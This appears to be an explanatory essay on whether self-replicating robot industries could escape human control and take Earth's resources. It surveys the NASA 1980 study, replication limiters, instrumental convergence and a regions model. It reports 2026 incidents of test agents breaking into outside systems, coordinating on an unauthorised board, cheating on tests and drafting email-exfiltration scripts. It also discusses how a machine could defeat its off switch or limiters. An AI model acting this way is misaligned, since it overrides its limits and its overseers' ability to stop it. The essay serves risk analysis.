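# Could advanced robots escape human control and exploit Earth? The argument, the timescale and the resources of the Solar System

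## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

A robot takeover of Earth's resources is a hypothetical event in which machines that run their own mines, power plants and factories escape human control and use the planet's matter and energy for their own ends. Engineers and mathematicians have worked on machines that copy themselves since the late 1940s, mostly in the hope of cheap goods or a cheap way into space. The worry that machines might displace people is much older. Nobody has yet built a large machine that can reproduce itself from raw materials, and estimates of when a takeover could happen range from a few years to centuries.

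The claim needs four things to be true at once:

- The industry condition: machines can run an industry and expand it.
- The control condition: people lose control of that industry.
- The use condition: the machines have a use for Earth's resources.
- The restraint condition: nothing makes the machines spare Earth, whether a built-in rule, a bargain, a cost or a threat.

The claim fails if any one of its four conditions is false. It is harder to estimate how likely all four are to be true. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the claim would have about a 6 percent chance of being true (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). But the conditions are related, because the mistake that let the machines escape control might well have damaged the rules that protected Earth too. If the four were always true or false together, the chance would be 50 percent.

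Sceptics tend to attack only one of the conditions. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, doubt the industry condition, at least for now. They call a machine that gathers all its own raw materials and builds a complete copy of itself "a distant dream". But they also warn that even simple machines, if they could reproduce and evolve, might deprive living things of matter, energy and space. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, reject the control condition. They expect governments to regulate such machines tightly, and they favour designs that cannot multiply in the wild because they need either broadcast instructions or a "vitamin" that nature does not supply. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in effect denies the use condition, since almost all the resources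 of the Solar System lie beyond Earth. The oldest objection is to the restraint condition, and comes from the English writer Samuel Butler. He argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would treat people kindly because they would need them.

### Terms, and two neighbouring dangers

A robot industry consists of machine-run mines, power plants and factories that can build more of the same with little or no human labour. A self-replicating system is a machine, or a set of machines, that can make a complete working copy of itself from raw materials. The two ideas are nearly the same, because a robot industry can replicate itself even if no single robot can, as long as the robots and other machines can together make every machine in the industry. The NASA team discussed at the end of this history likewise said that a nation whose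 entire industrial base ran without labour would be, for practical purposes, a self-replicating system.

Closure is the share of a robot industry's parts that the industry can make itself. An industry that weighs a million tonnes and has 90 percent closure by weight must get 100,000 tonnes of parts from people to double in size. If people stop sending them, growth stops. At full closure, the industry needs nothing from people. Taylor and Dorin distinguish production closure, the ability to make every component, from material closure, the ability to collect every raw material from the surroundings. A factory with production closure could still depend on a ship that brings it copper.

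The doubling time is the time a robot industry takes to double in size. Ten doublings multiply its size by about a thousand, and thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion, so the doubling time usually matters more than the size of the first factory.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the machines. It does not require a revolt. In Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, automatic factories keep stripping the land of minerals after a war because the survivors have no way to tell them it is over. Superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at almost all mental work, would make the industry and control conditions easier to meet, but it is not one of the four conditions. The NASA team thought that replicating machines might become a threat whatever their intelligence.

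Two related dangers are distinct from a robot takeover. People could ruin the planet with robots that stay fully under their control. That would be the old problem of greed or carelessness with a more powerful tool, and the remedy would lie in law and politics. An AI system could also do enormous harm without robots or a machine industry, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Evidence for either danger is at best indirect evidence for a robot takeover.

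### The sunlight figures

Energy sets the scale of the dispute. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of that, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The first division is

3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹

so Earth catches one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Geometry gives the same answer. By the time sunlight reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. The area of the disc, divided by the area of the sphere, is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 2.2 billion.

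The second division compares Earth's sunlight with human needs:

1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 2 × 10¹³ W = 8,500

The sunlight that reaches Earth would be a large prize for a young industry starting here, because it carries 8,500 times the energy people now use. Sceptics of the use condition doubt that Earth is worth taking, since it receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but an industry that starts on Earth would have that part within reach first. This sunlight is already in use, because it grows crops and drives the weather.

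### From Butler to Dyson

Butler wrote his letter less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and signed it "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which people play the part that natural selection plays for plants and animals. He saw the pocket watch, for example, as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought domestication might even suit us, because machines would need human beings to feed them, repair them and, above all, help them reproduce. Yet he recommended that people destroy every machine immediately, and it is hard to tell how far he was joking.

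Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines still needed people in order to reproduce, but he saw that this might not last. He wrote to The Press that machines would depend on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and that people had every interest in supplying those organs. His argument for restraint fails at full closure, when machines can reproduce without people.

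Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so we should expect them to take control at some stage, much as Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing gave a reason to take the control condition seriously, but he discussed only machine minds, not mines or factories.

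The idea of the factories came from the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* (2020) gives him almost sole credit for the early theory of self-reproducing machines. Many people thought such a machine impossible in principle. They reasoned that, to copy itself, it must contain a description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description twice. His machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up parts, throws back any that don't match the tape, and joins the others until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the new machine, without needing to interpret it, and switches the new machine on. He later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of simple cells, each with 29 possible states. He showed that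 self-reproduction was logically possible, but his machine was supplied with ready-made parts, so the problem of closure did not arise.

In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that would build copies of itself from raw materials instead of ready-made parts. It would stand on a seashore, run on sunlight, and take nitrogen from the air, magnesium from the water and silicon from the sand. People would harvest the copies. Freitas and Merkle know of no earlier proposal for putting self-replicating machines to practical use. Moore judged the scheme by how quickly the population doubled, a measure people still use. He thought doubling in six months or a year would be a great success, while doubling only as fast as money at compound interest would make the machines a poor investment. At one doubling a year, a single machine would have more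 than a billion descendants in 30 years. Because the machines would soon fill the oceans and continents, Moore called for international controls and for areas set aside for production and harvest. He also wanted each machine to copy its blueprint exactly, in case later generations took on undesirable traits. He did not discuss the possibility that the machines might resist being harvested.

In 1972 the physicist Freeman Dyson extended the idea to the Solar System in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. He imagined a single "egg" machine whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He thought this would end economic scarcity if used wisely, but would quickly lead to ecological disaster if not. Dyson expected people to limit such machines on Earth for the sake of beauty and ecology,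 and to let them multiply on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could use sunlight and rock. All this depends on the programs always remaining under human control, which Dyson asserted in one sentence without giving an argument.

### The NASA summer study of 1980

Freitas and Merkle recount how the study that tried to work out the engineering nearly left out self-replication. In June 1979 a NASA workshop took as a sample task making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that weight would need 6,000 years, but one that first built more factories would need less than 20. NASA then funded a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California in the summer of 1980. Its leaders informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial. In the third week Robert Frosch, the head of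 NASA, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody look at them. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) broke away to do so.

The four proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory in their chapter of the final report, Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). It would land on the Moon and use local materials and sunlight to copy its own mass in about a year. People on Earth would be able to reprogram it remotely. The financial case looked extremely good. Even if the original factory's yearly output were worth only 1 percent of its cost, after 20 years of growth to a thousand times its original size it would repay its investors in eight months, with inflation at 10 percent. This calculation assumes that the extra goods wouldn't lower prices, but the team warned that they would.

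NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the plan. Years later, robotics chiefs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Southern California were still telling an enthusiast that self-replication was too difficult, too slow to develop and unnecessary for their missions. Others, including Philip Metzger and colleagues, kept working on the idea. *More Recent Developments* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes the Metzger group's 2013 model of lunar industry.

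Section 5.5, on implications, is the part of the chapter that bears on a takeover. The team had little time to work on it and called it a blueprint for further study. It opens by contrasting Earth with space. A compact system that replicated freely on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, and might smother them in its waste. In orbit or on the Moon there would be no established human presence to compete with, and the machines would enrich Earth as colonies in the New World had enriched their parent nations. The comparison is a poor one, because the New World had inhabitants and many of the colonies broke away. The contrast also concerns where people would be wise to put the machines, not where machines outside human control would go.

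One complaint was that replicators on Earth would amount to strip-mining robots. The team replied that a society so rich could afford to care for the landscape, and that the machines could restore the land after mining it. That answer works only while people control the machines. The team knew this, and next considered whether artificial intelligences or replicating machines might become adversaries.

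The team doubted that a built-in rule, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, would prevent this. A machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself to some degree, and could then program its way around the rule. Fixing the rule in hardware would not help much, because a machine that repairs itself can rewire itself. Leaving the safety device out of the machine's stored description of its own body would not help either, because Laing had already shown in theory that a machine could reproduce by inspecting itself, without such a description. The team judged it nearly impossible to guarantee good behaviour. They added, without giving evidence, that machines could learn right from wrong and would probably keep to a moral code more faithfully than people do.

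They were more confident about limiting the machines' numbers. A counter in the machine's instructions could end replication after a set number of generations. A radio signal from Earth could cut a factory's main power supply, which is in one place, whereas an animal has energy in every cell. Swarms of small machines, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes each, worried them more, and they suggested using predator machines to take these apart. They argued that a predator force that grew steadily could contain prey that grew exponentially, as long as destruction was much faster than replication. Timing matters more than they acknowledged, because a force that destroys 1,000 machines a month can contain a population that grows by 10 percent a month only while it numbers fewer than 10,000.

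The best pages deal with what the team called the unpluggability problem. The team gave two reasons to doubt the comforting and common belief that people can always pull the plug. First, people depend on machines so much that nobody could unplug all the computers, or the Social Security Administration, without great harm. Second, a sufficiently capable machine might learn to protect its plug, as people learn to protect themselves. So the team asked what would be the simplest machine that could find and defeat an off switch inside itself. They reached no firm answer, but thought it would need at least four abilities: to form new concepts, to inspect itself, to write its own programs, and to rebuild its own hardware (mainly where the switch is a physical one). They left open, as an urgent question, whether these four are enough. A machine that lacks any one of them should be safe to unplug.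 But a factory meant to run for years on the Moon without people must inspect and repair itself, so it would already need much of what is on the list.

Machines might also drift out of control without being clever. If one replicator neglected its work to copy itself, its descendants would inherit this behavior and soon outnumber the rest. The team reasoned that machines that helped their own kind and dismantled others would spread in the same way, as would machines that faked the signs of kinship to get repairs and materials. Nobody would have to program this behavior, but it could only evolve if errors passed from parent to copy, so Moore's insistence on exact copying has some force. Freitas and Merkle report a later version of this idea, a guideline that developers encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it.

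The team mostly collected opinions about what would happen to people living alongside such machines, rather than arguing for one. They quoted one writer who asked whether humans would become household pets, and another who said outright that machines would drive carbon-based life to extinction. They wondered whether machines with social lives as complex as ours would have a claim to emancipation. They described four possible outcomes: people dominate the machines, the machines dominate people, the two live apart as separate species, or they form a symbiosis in which people live inside vast self-reproducing habitats. The team preferred symbiosis because they found it the most exciting.

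## How could robots slip out of human control?

People could lose control of a robot industry without anyone planning it. They might hand over decisions one at a time, because machines decide better or faster. Training might leave machines with goals their makers never intended. Copying errors might favour machines that multiply instead of working. And once an industry makes all its own parts, people can no longer control it by withholding them. The NASA team of 1980 could only theorise about these problems, but AI companies have since seen some of them happen in software.

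### Handing over decisions

People could hand over control even if every machine worked perfectly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI that can do the work removes that need. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human planners and officers will face the same pressure from its rivals. A government that depends on taxes from automated firms then has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already tends to happen in countries that depend on oil revenue.

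Kulveit and colleagues' argument about AI in general also applies to Earth's resources. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy booms. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, a mine, a steelworks and a robot factory might each have an AI manager that faithfully maximises profit and sells mostly to the other two businesses. A mine owner who orders a slowdown to protect a river or a town would lose sales to owners who don't, and may soon lose the mine.

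Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of account for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse them, and that expecting very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. He is probably right that the slide would not be smooth, but opposition has to come early, because a strike has no force once machines do the work. Conflict can also speed up the handover to machines. Jedlička describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped to draw large sums into military science.

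Distance gives people another reason to delegate work to robots in space. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) considers that delay manageable for many tasks, though robots would need some automation for fine work. A round trip to the main asteroid belt takes between about 20 and 70 minutes, because the belt's asteroids are about 1.2 to 4.2 times as far from Earth as the Sun is, depending on orbital positions. If a drill jammed there, an operator on Earth would find out at least ten minutes later, and a correction would take at least another ten minutes to arrive.

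Labour costs are another reason to give the robots more autonomy. If one person could supervise 100 robots, a billion robots would need ten million supervisors. Metzger's plan therefore starts with robots that people steer from Earth and ends with an industry that they supervise only loosely, most of which then moves to the asteroid belt. The signal delay alone would not stop people from shutting down such an industry, because an hour is short compared with the months or years the industry would take to double in size. Knowing when to shut it down would be harder, because with nobody there, people would have to rely on the machines' own reports.

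### Goals that training did not intend

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They give a system many tasks, score the results, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a high score doesn't always mean the work was done well. If fooling the scorer earns as high a score as doing the task, training can strengthen a habit of fooling scorers, and the developers may not find out until the system meets a task where the two require different behaviour. For example, a mining robot rewarded for the tonnage it reports could learn either to mine more or to exaggerate its reports.

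The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI-testing group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, and 688 joined the attack, according to a Greek news report, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their test, but almost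 all of them took part anyway.

OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks, and they looked for other ways to get a pass. That fits the account of training above, but a more innocent explanation is also possible. OpenAI called the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and an agent in a hacking test could easily go from the assigned hacking to a real break-in. This doesn't easily explain another of OpenAI's findings, which Newsbeast also reports, that agents cheated in tests unrelated to hacking, including one on a protein database and one on a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, took the cheating as a sign that the problem may have deeper causes.

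The break-in ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the attack exposed some private data, although OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a speech, quoted in Hindustan Times's *‘Significant loss of control’*, that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI could not stop agents whose activity it had not noticed, so in that sense it lost control for some days and then recovered it.

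Other companies had similar trouble. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several cases from 2026. Between April and July, Claude models made by Anthropic got into the systems of three real organisations during tests, and in May one of Google's Gemini models did the same to three companies. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist hostile instructions hidden in what they read.

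People can also easily mistake ordinary technical failures for the work of rogue machines. After failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK attributed the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

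All the confirmed cases involved software agents that acted for hours or days. They had no mines, power plants or factories, and they ran on computers and electricity that people supplied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Even that swarm would depend on people to repair its computers and keep the power on. Because capable systems ignored limits they had correctly identified, the incidents are evidence for the control condition, but not evidence that machines can run an industry.

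### Copying errors and selection

The NASA team warned about replicators that copy themselves instead of working, and a simple example shows how they could spread. Suppose people keep a population of a million machines, replacing only those that wear out, and one machine develops a fault that makes it copy itself once a year. Its copies inherit the fault. After ten years there are about a thousand faulty machines, roughly 0.1% of the population, which inspectors could easily miss. After twenty years there are about a million (2²⁰), as many as all the other machines combined. The faulty machines are therefore still rare for most of the time people have to catch them.

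This can only happen if a machine still works after an error in its blueprint. Living things often survive small changes to their genes, but most random changes to a smelter's plans would produce a smelter that doesn't work. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "error tolerance is the root of all evolvability." Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor measure of the danger of a runaway, and cites Eric Drexler's work on how machines and organisms differ in their capacity to evolve. Designers could build a factory that tolerates worn bearings and failed motors but has an encrypted blueprint that any copying error makes useless.

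Errors might also kill the machines off, but selection works against this because only machines that still work go on copying. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, discusses other writers' claims that self-replicating probes must fail after a certain number of generations. A whole population would die out only if errors came so fast that most copies were useless, and nobody would pay for machines like that.

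### Full closure

The simplest check on a robot industry is to stop sending it parts. According to Metzger, the NASA team's lunar factory could make only 80 percent of the mass of a new factory. Each new 100-ton factory would therefore need 20 tons of parts launched to it, and whoever launched them could end the growth by stopping. The existing machines would keep running, but they too would eventually need spares.

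Metzger wants the industry to reach full closure, the stage at which it needs no more imports, because anything sent from Earth needs an expensive rocket. Full closure would not in itself free the machines, since an industry that makes all its own parts may still obey orders. But if the machines stopped obeying, people could no longer respond by withholding imports, the remedy they would try first.

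### A cap on the number of copies

Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, has proposed a physical form of the generation counter that the NASA team suggested. His design, described in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022), is based on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that get shorter each time a human cell divides, until the cell stops dividing. Each machine would store its blueprint in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells attached. It would physically remove one of these cells before making copies, which would inherit the shorter tail. Replication would end when the tail ran out. Ellery prefers physical removal to a number in software because it is more robust.

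The length of the tail sets the size of the population. If each machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If each machine makes two copies of itself, 13 generations give 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines. A mistake that added eleven cells to the tail would allow 24 generations and about 280 billion machines.

Ellery points out the main weakness himself. A machine that makes two copies per generation needs a second counter to stop it at two, and if that counter fails, the machine may copy itself without limit. He compares this to cancer. Between 85 and 90 percent of human tumours contain active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so the biological limit on copying often fails in the cells where it matters most. As a backup, he suggests a stored computer virus that would wreck the machine's control networks if the machine began a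 third copy.

How much would a backup help? Suppose a limiter fails once in every 10⁹ copies, and the machines make 10⁹ copies. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. One failure may be enough, because the descendants inherit it and nothing then limits their numbers. Now add a second limiter with the same failure rate. If the two fail independently, both fail together once in 10¹⁸ copies, and the chance that this happens anywhere among 10⁹ copies is about one in a billion.

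That result depends almost entirely on the limiters failing independently. If one failure in a hundred instead has a cause that disables both, such as a flaw in the copying software they share, both fail together once in 10¹¹ copies. The chance of at least one double failure is then about 1 percent, ten million times higher than before. If the limiters always fail together, the second adds no protection and the chance returns to 63 percent. A machine that can disable its limiters and has a reason to do so can be expected to disable both, because the same reason applies to each.

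Engineers would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a limiter fails less than once in a billion copies. With two independent limiters, they would only need to show that each fails less than once in a million copies, which takes about three million trials per limiter. The risk that both limiters fail in at least one of a billion copies would then be about 0.1 percent. But testing each limiter separately cannot show that the two are independent.

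Ellery himself doubts that runaway replication is realistic. He told Universe Today, for *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that machines could spread only as far as available resources allowed. That limit is less reassuring in an asteroid belt, where resources are more plentiful, than on a bare patch of the Moon. Limiting the number of machines also would not restore control over 1.6 million that people could no longer direct.

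### Withheld parts and instructions

Freitas and Merkle favour two designs, one that keeps the machine's instructions outside it and one that relies on a "vitamin", an essential part that must be supplied from outside. A vitamin is a strong safeguard if it is needed in bulk. If it makes up 1 percent of an industry's mass, a million-tonne industry needs 10,000 tonnes of it to double, and nobody could smuggle that much. But the parts that are hardest to make in space, such as advanced computer chips, are also light. If each 100-tonne factory needs 100 grams of chips, a stolen one-tonne crate of them would supply 10,000 factories.

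Withholding instructions works in nature. Freitas and Merkle describe an experiment on the messages that carry instructions from a cell's nucleus to the parts that build proteins. Blocking one kind of message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98 percent. Whether a 98 percent cut would be enough to control replicating machines depends on how the remaining 2 percent of copying happens. If every machine copied itself at 2 percent of its normal speed, a doubling time of one year would become 50 years. If instead 2 percent of the machines went on copying at full speed, they would replace all the others in less than six years.

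Broadcast control also fails safely if machines stop when they lose the signal. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. A factory among the asteroids could similarly have a permit to replicate that expired every month unless people renewed it, so an hour's signal delay would hardly matter. Machines that could rebuild their own receivers might still defeat this safeguard, as might operators tired of losing production whenever the link failed. Built-in switches have a mixed record so far. Freitas and Merkle report that genes added to stop modified crops from breeding with neighbouring plants had only limited success.

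### A hierarchy of control

In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), Georg von Tiesenhausen, one of the four engineers behind the NASA factory, proposed up to three systems to control it. The lowest compares the state of the factory with a stored model and corrects any deviation. The second deals with the surroundings using stored programs and some learning. An optional third can reason and solve new problems, but von Tiesenhausen would block its access to the lowest system and install it only at the higher levels of a large complex of factories.

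Several of his rules would make escape harder. Growth stops when the complex reaches its planned capacity. Factories can then dismantle their replication machinery and use the parts for production. If a copying error appears in one unit, a higher level reprograms that unit. The original factory keeps the supervisory program and passes only subordinate programs to its copies, so a stray copy would lack the plan for the whole.

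This deals quite well with errors in the copies, but it makes the original factory a single point of failure, because nothing in the scheme reprograms the supervisor if it has an error or an unintended goal. The priorities are also a problem, because von Tiesenhausen gives each factory the basic duty of keeping itself fully functional, which normally overrides any other duty. Taken literally, this means a factory would treat an order to shut down as a fault to repair. He also wants the control systems to ignore outside signals that are not vital to the factory, so designers would have to make sure that a stop signal from Earth counted as vital. Von Tiesenhausen offered the scheme as a first outline, and he listed how much humans should intervene, and at what points, among the open questions at the end.

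### Dangerous research away from Earth

Metzger takes seriously the possibility that AI and robotics could destroy humanity, and suggests that researchers do the risky work on computers off Earth. He calls this "not a complete solution". Distance would help against a machine that has to travel, such as a replicator that could spread across a continent. It would help much less against software, which can get from the Moon to Earth in little over a second on any link the researchers use for their work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to travel physically. Moving the work off Earth would also give up an advantage, because an escaped program on Earth still depends on power stations that people run, while one on the Moon might be near an industry that can maintain itself.

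Metzger argues that the industry would not be a threat by itself, because it needs no general intelligence, only the kind of automation that factories on Earth already use for simple tasks. He has a point, since a machine that cannot plan cannot work out how to avoid being turned off. But simple machines can still carry copying errors, and people can still come to depend on them too much to turn them off. His own requirements also go well beyond simple tasks. By the time the industry becomes self-sufficient, its robots must do all the mining, manufacturing and construction with minimal human help, and he expects them to learn for themselves in untidy surroundings. He notes with approval that a factory robot can already pass what it has learned to every other robot in the plant at once. A harmful program could spread the same way, so unsafe software loaded into one robot, by a person or another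 machine, could endanger the whole industry.

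## Why would machines want Earth's matter and energy?

A takeover requires machines that both escape human control and have a use for Earth's resources. A factory that ignored every order could still stand idle. The usual argument is that matter and energy help with almost any task, so machines with almost any goal would have a reason to collect them. This argument does not rely on greed, hatred or any special interest in Earth.

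### Instrumental goals

People pursue some goals for their own sake and others, such as money, because they help achieve another goal. Philosophers call the first kind final goals and the second kind instrumental goals. When they say a machine has a goal, they mean only that it tends to choose actions that bring about a certain result, whether or not it has feelings.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with a seemingly harmless example, a robot built only to win as many chess games as possible. The robot would play better with more computing power and could not play if someone unplugged it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that it could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to rob banks. It would also benefit from getting resources early, because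 it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. Most resources are in space, so he expects such machines to explore it. He also expects them to take what others already hold, by any method that works, from trade to murder. These predictions apply only if nothing in a machine's goals counts against such behavior. Omohundro recommends both giving machines cooperative goals and using laws to restrain them.

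The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include survival, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans.

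A machine could use extra matter and energy to think faster, keep backups or build defences, so it might not stop once it had enough. Bostrom concedes that people often pile up wealth for status, which would mean nothing to a machine without a social life. Once a machine could launch a self-copying probe, it could reach the resources of many other star systems with little more effort than the first probe took. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to mine other places, to protect that planet and calculate how best to run it.

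Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited expansion applies to a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. He says agents without an easy way to get resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and that rivals complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. Robots in a young industry would have neither advantage, so they would have to judge whether each mine was worth the effort.

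### The regions model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up resources, produce them, or both. It can spend in one region what it gained in another. It gives the final state of each region a score and chooses the plan with the highest total:

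U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, meaning that the region's score is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if some operation there produces more resources than it uses and the surplus lets the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. The proof is short, and they admit that the result will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument.

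Their example is a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into a useless X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores points only for 1s in regions it cares about.

In a simple example, a workshop and a human region have ten cells each. The workshop's cells are all 0s, and the agent scores one point for each one it converts to a 1. The human region has four 1s and six 0s in a pattern its inhabitants like, but its cells are worth no points to the agent. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn five workshop cells to convert the other five, and scores 5. If it burns all ten human cells instead, it can convert the whole workshop and score 10.

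Extraction takes no energy in this universe. If burning each human cell took 0.4 units of energy, the ten cells would yield a net 6 units. The agent would then burn two workshop cells for two more units, convert the remaining eight, and score 8, which is still better than 5. It would lose its reason to strip the human region only if extraction took at least as much energy as it yielded.

More resources elsewhere do not necessarily remove the agent's incentive to strip the human region. If we add a distant region of 1,000 cells, all 0s, where a 1 is also worth a point, the agent can score 505 without touching the human region and 510 by stripping it. The human region is now a tiny part of the total, but it is still worth the same five points. Extra resources remove the incentive only if the agent runs out of uses for them. For instance, if the distant cells could supply energy but 1s there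 were worth nothing, the agent could convert its whole workshop with distant energy and would gain nothing by burning human cells.

### Machines that care, and machines that can have enough

Now suppose the agent gives some value to 1s in the human region. With only the original two regions and free extraction, its best plan depends on how much a human 1 is worth compared with a workshop 1:

| Points for each 1 in the human region | Best plan | Human region at the end |
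|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Burn all ten human cells | Ten Xs |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Burn the six 0s and keep the four 1s | Four 1s and six Xs |
| More than 1 | Turn the six 0s into 1s, with energy from the workshop | Ten 1s |

The dividing line is at 0.5 because burning two human 1s gains only one more point in the workshop. People lose their pattern in all three cases, even when the agent cares more about their region than about its own workshop, because it values 1s rather than the pattern people care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would not leave people alone either.

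An agent that valued the pattern itself could behave much better. Stripping the region gains 5 points, so the agent would leave it alone only if it gave an untouched human region more than 5 points. An agent that gave it 6 would leave it alone at first, but would strip it if it later found a use for the workshop that doubled the value of each 1 there, because stripping would then gain 10 points.

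A satiable goal, which limited resources can satisfy completely, changes the result more. Suppose the agent wants only three 1s in its workshop. It can burn three workshop cells and convert three others, and it gains nothing from further resources. It then has no reason either to strip the human region or to spare it. Even a very small concern for the region, or a slight disadvantage to extracting its resources, would lead the agent to leave it alone.

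Bostrom doubts that satiable goals are this safe. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could never be certain that it had made them, so it might keep gathering resources to recheck its count. He adds that this happens only if the machine has no reason to avoid more checking, and that condition is very hard to meet. If completing the task is worth 1 point and the machine is already 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, all further checking is worth at most 0.001 points, so any concern for people worth more than that would stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a different problem. A machine that needs only a good enough result might get it by building a second machine that is harder to satisfy.

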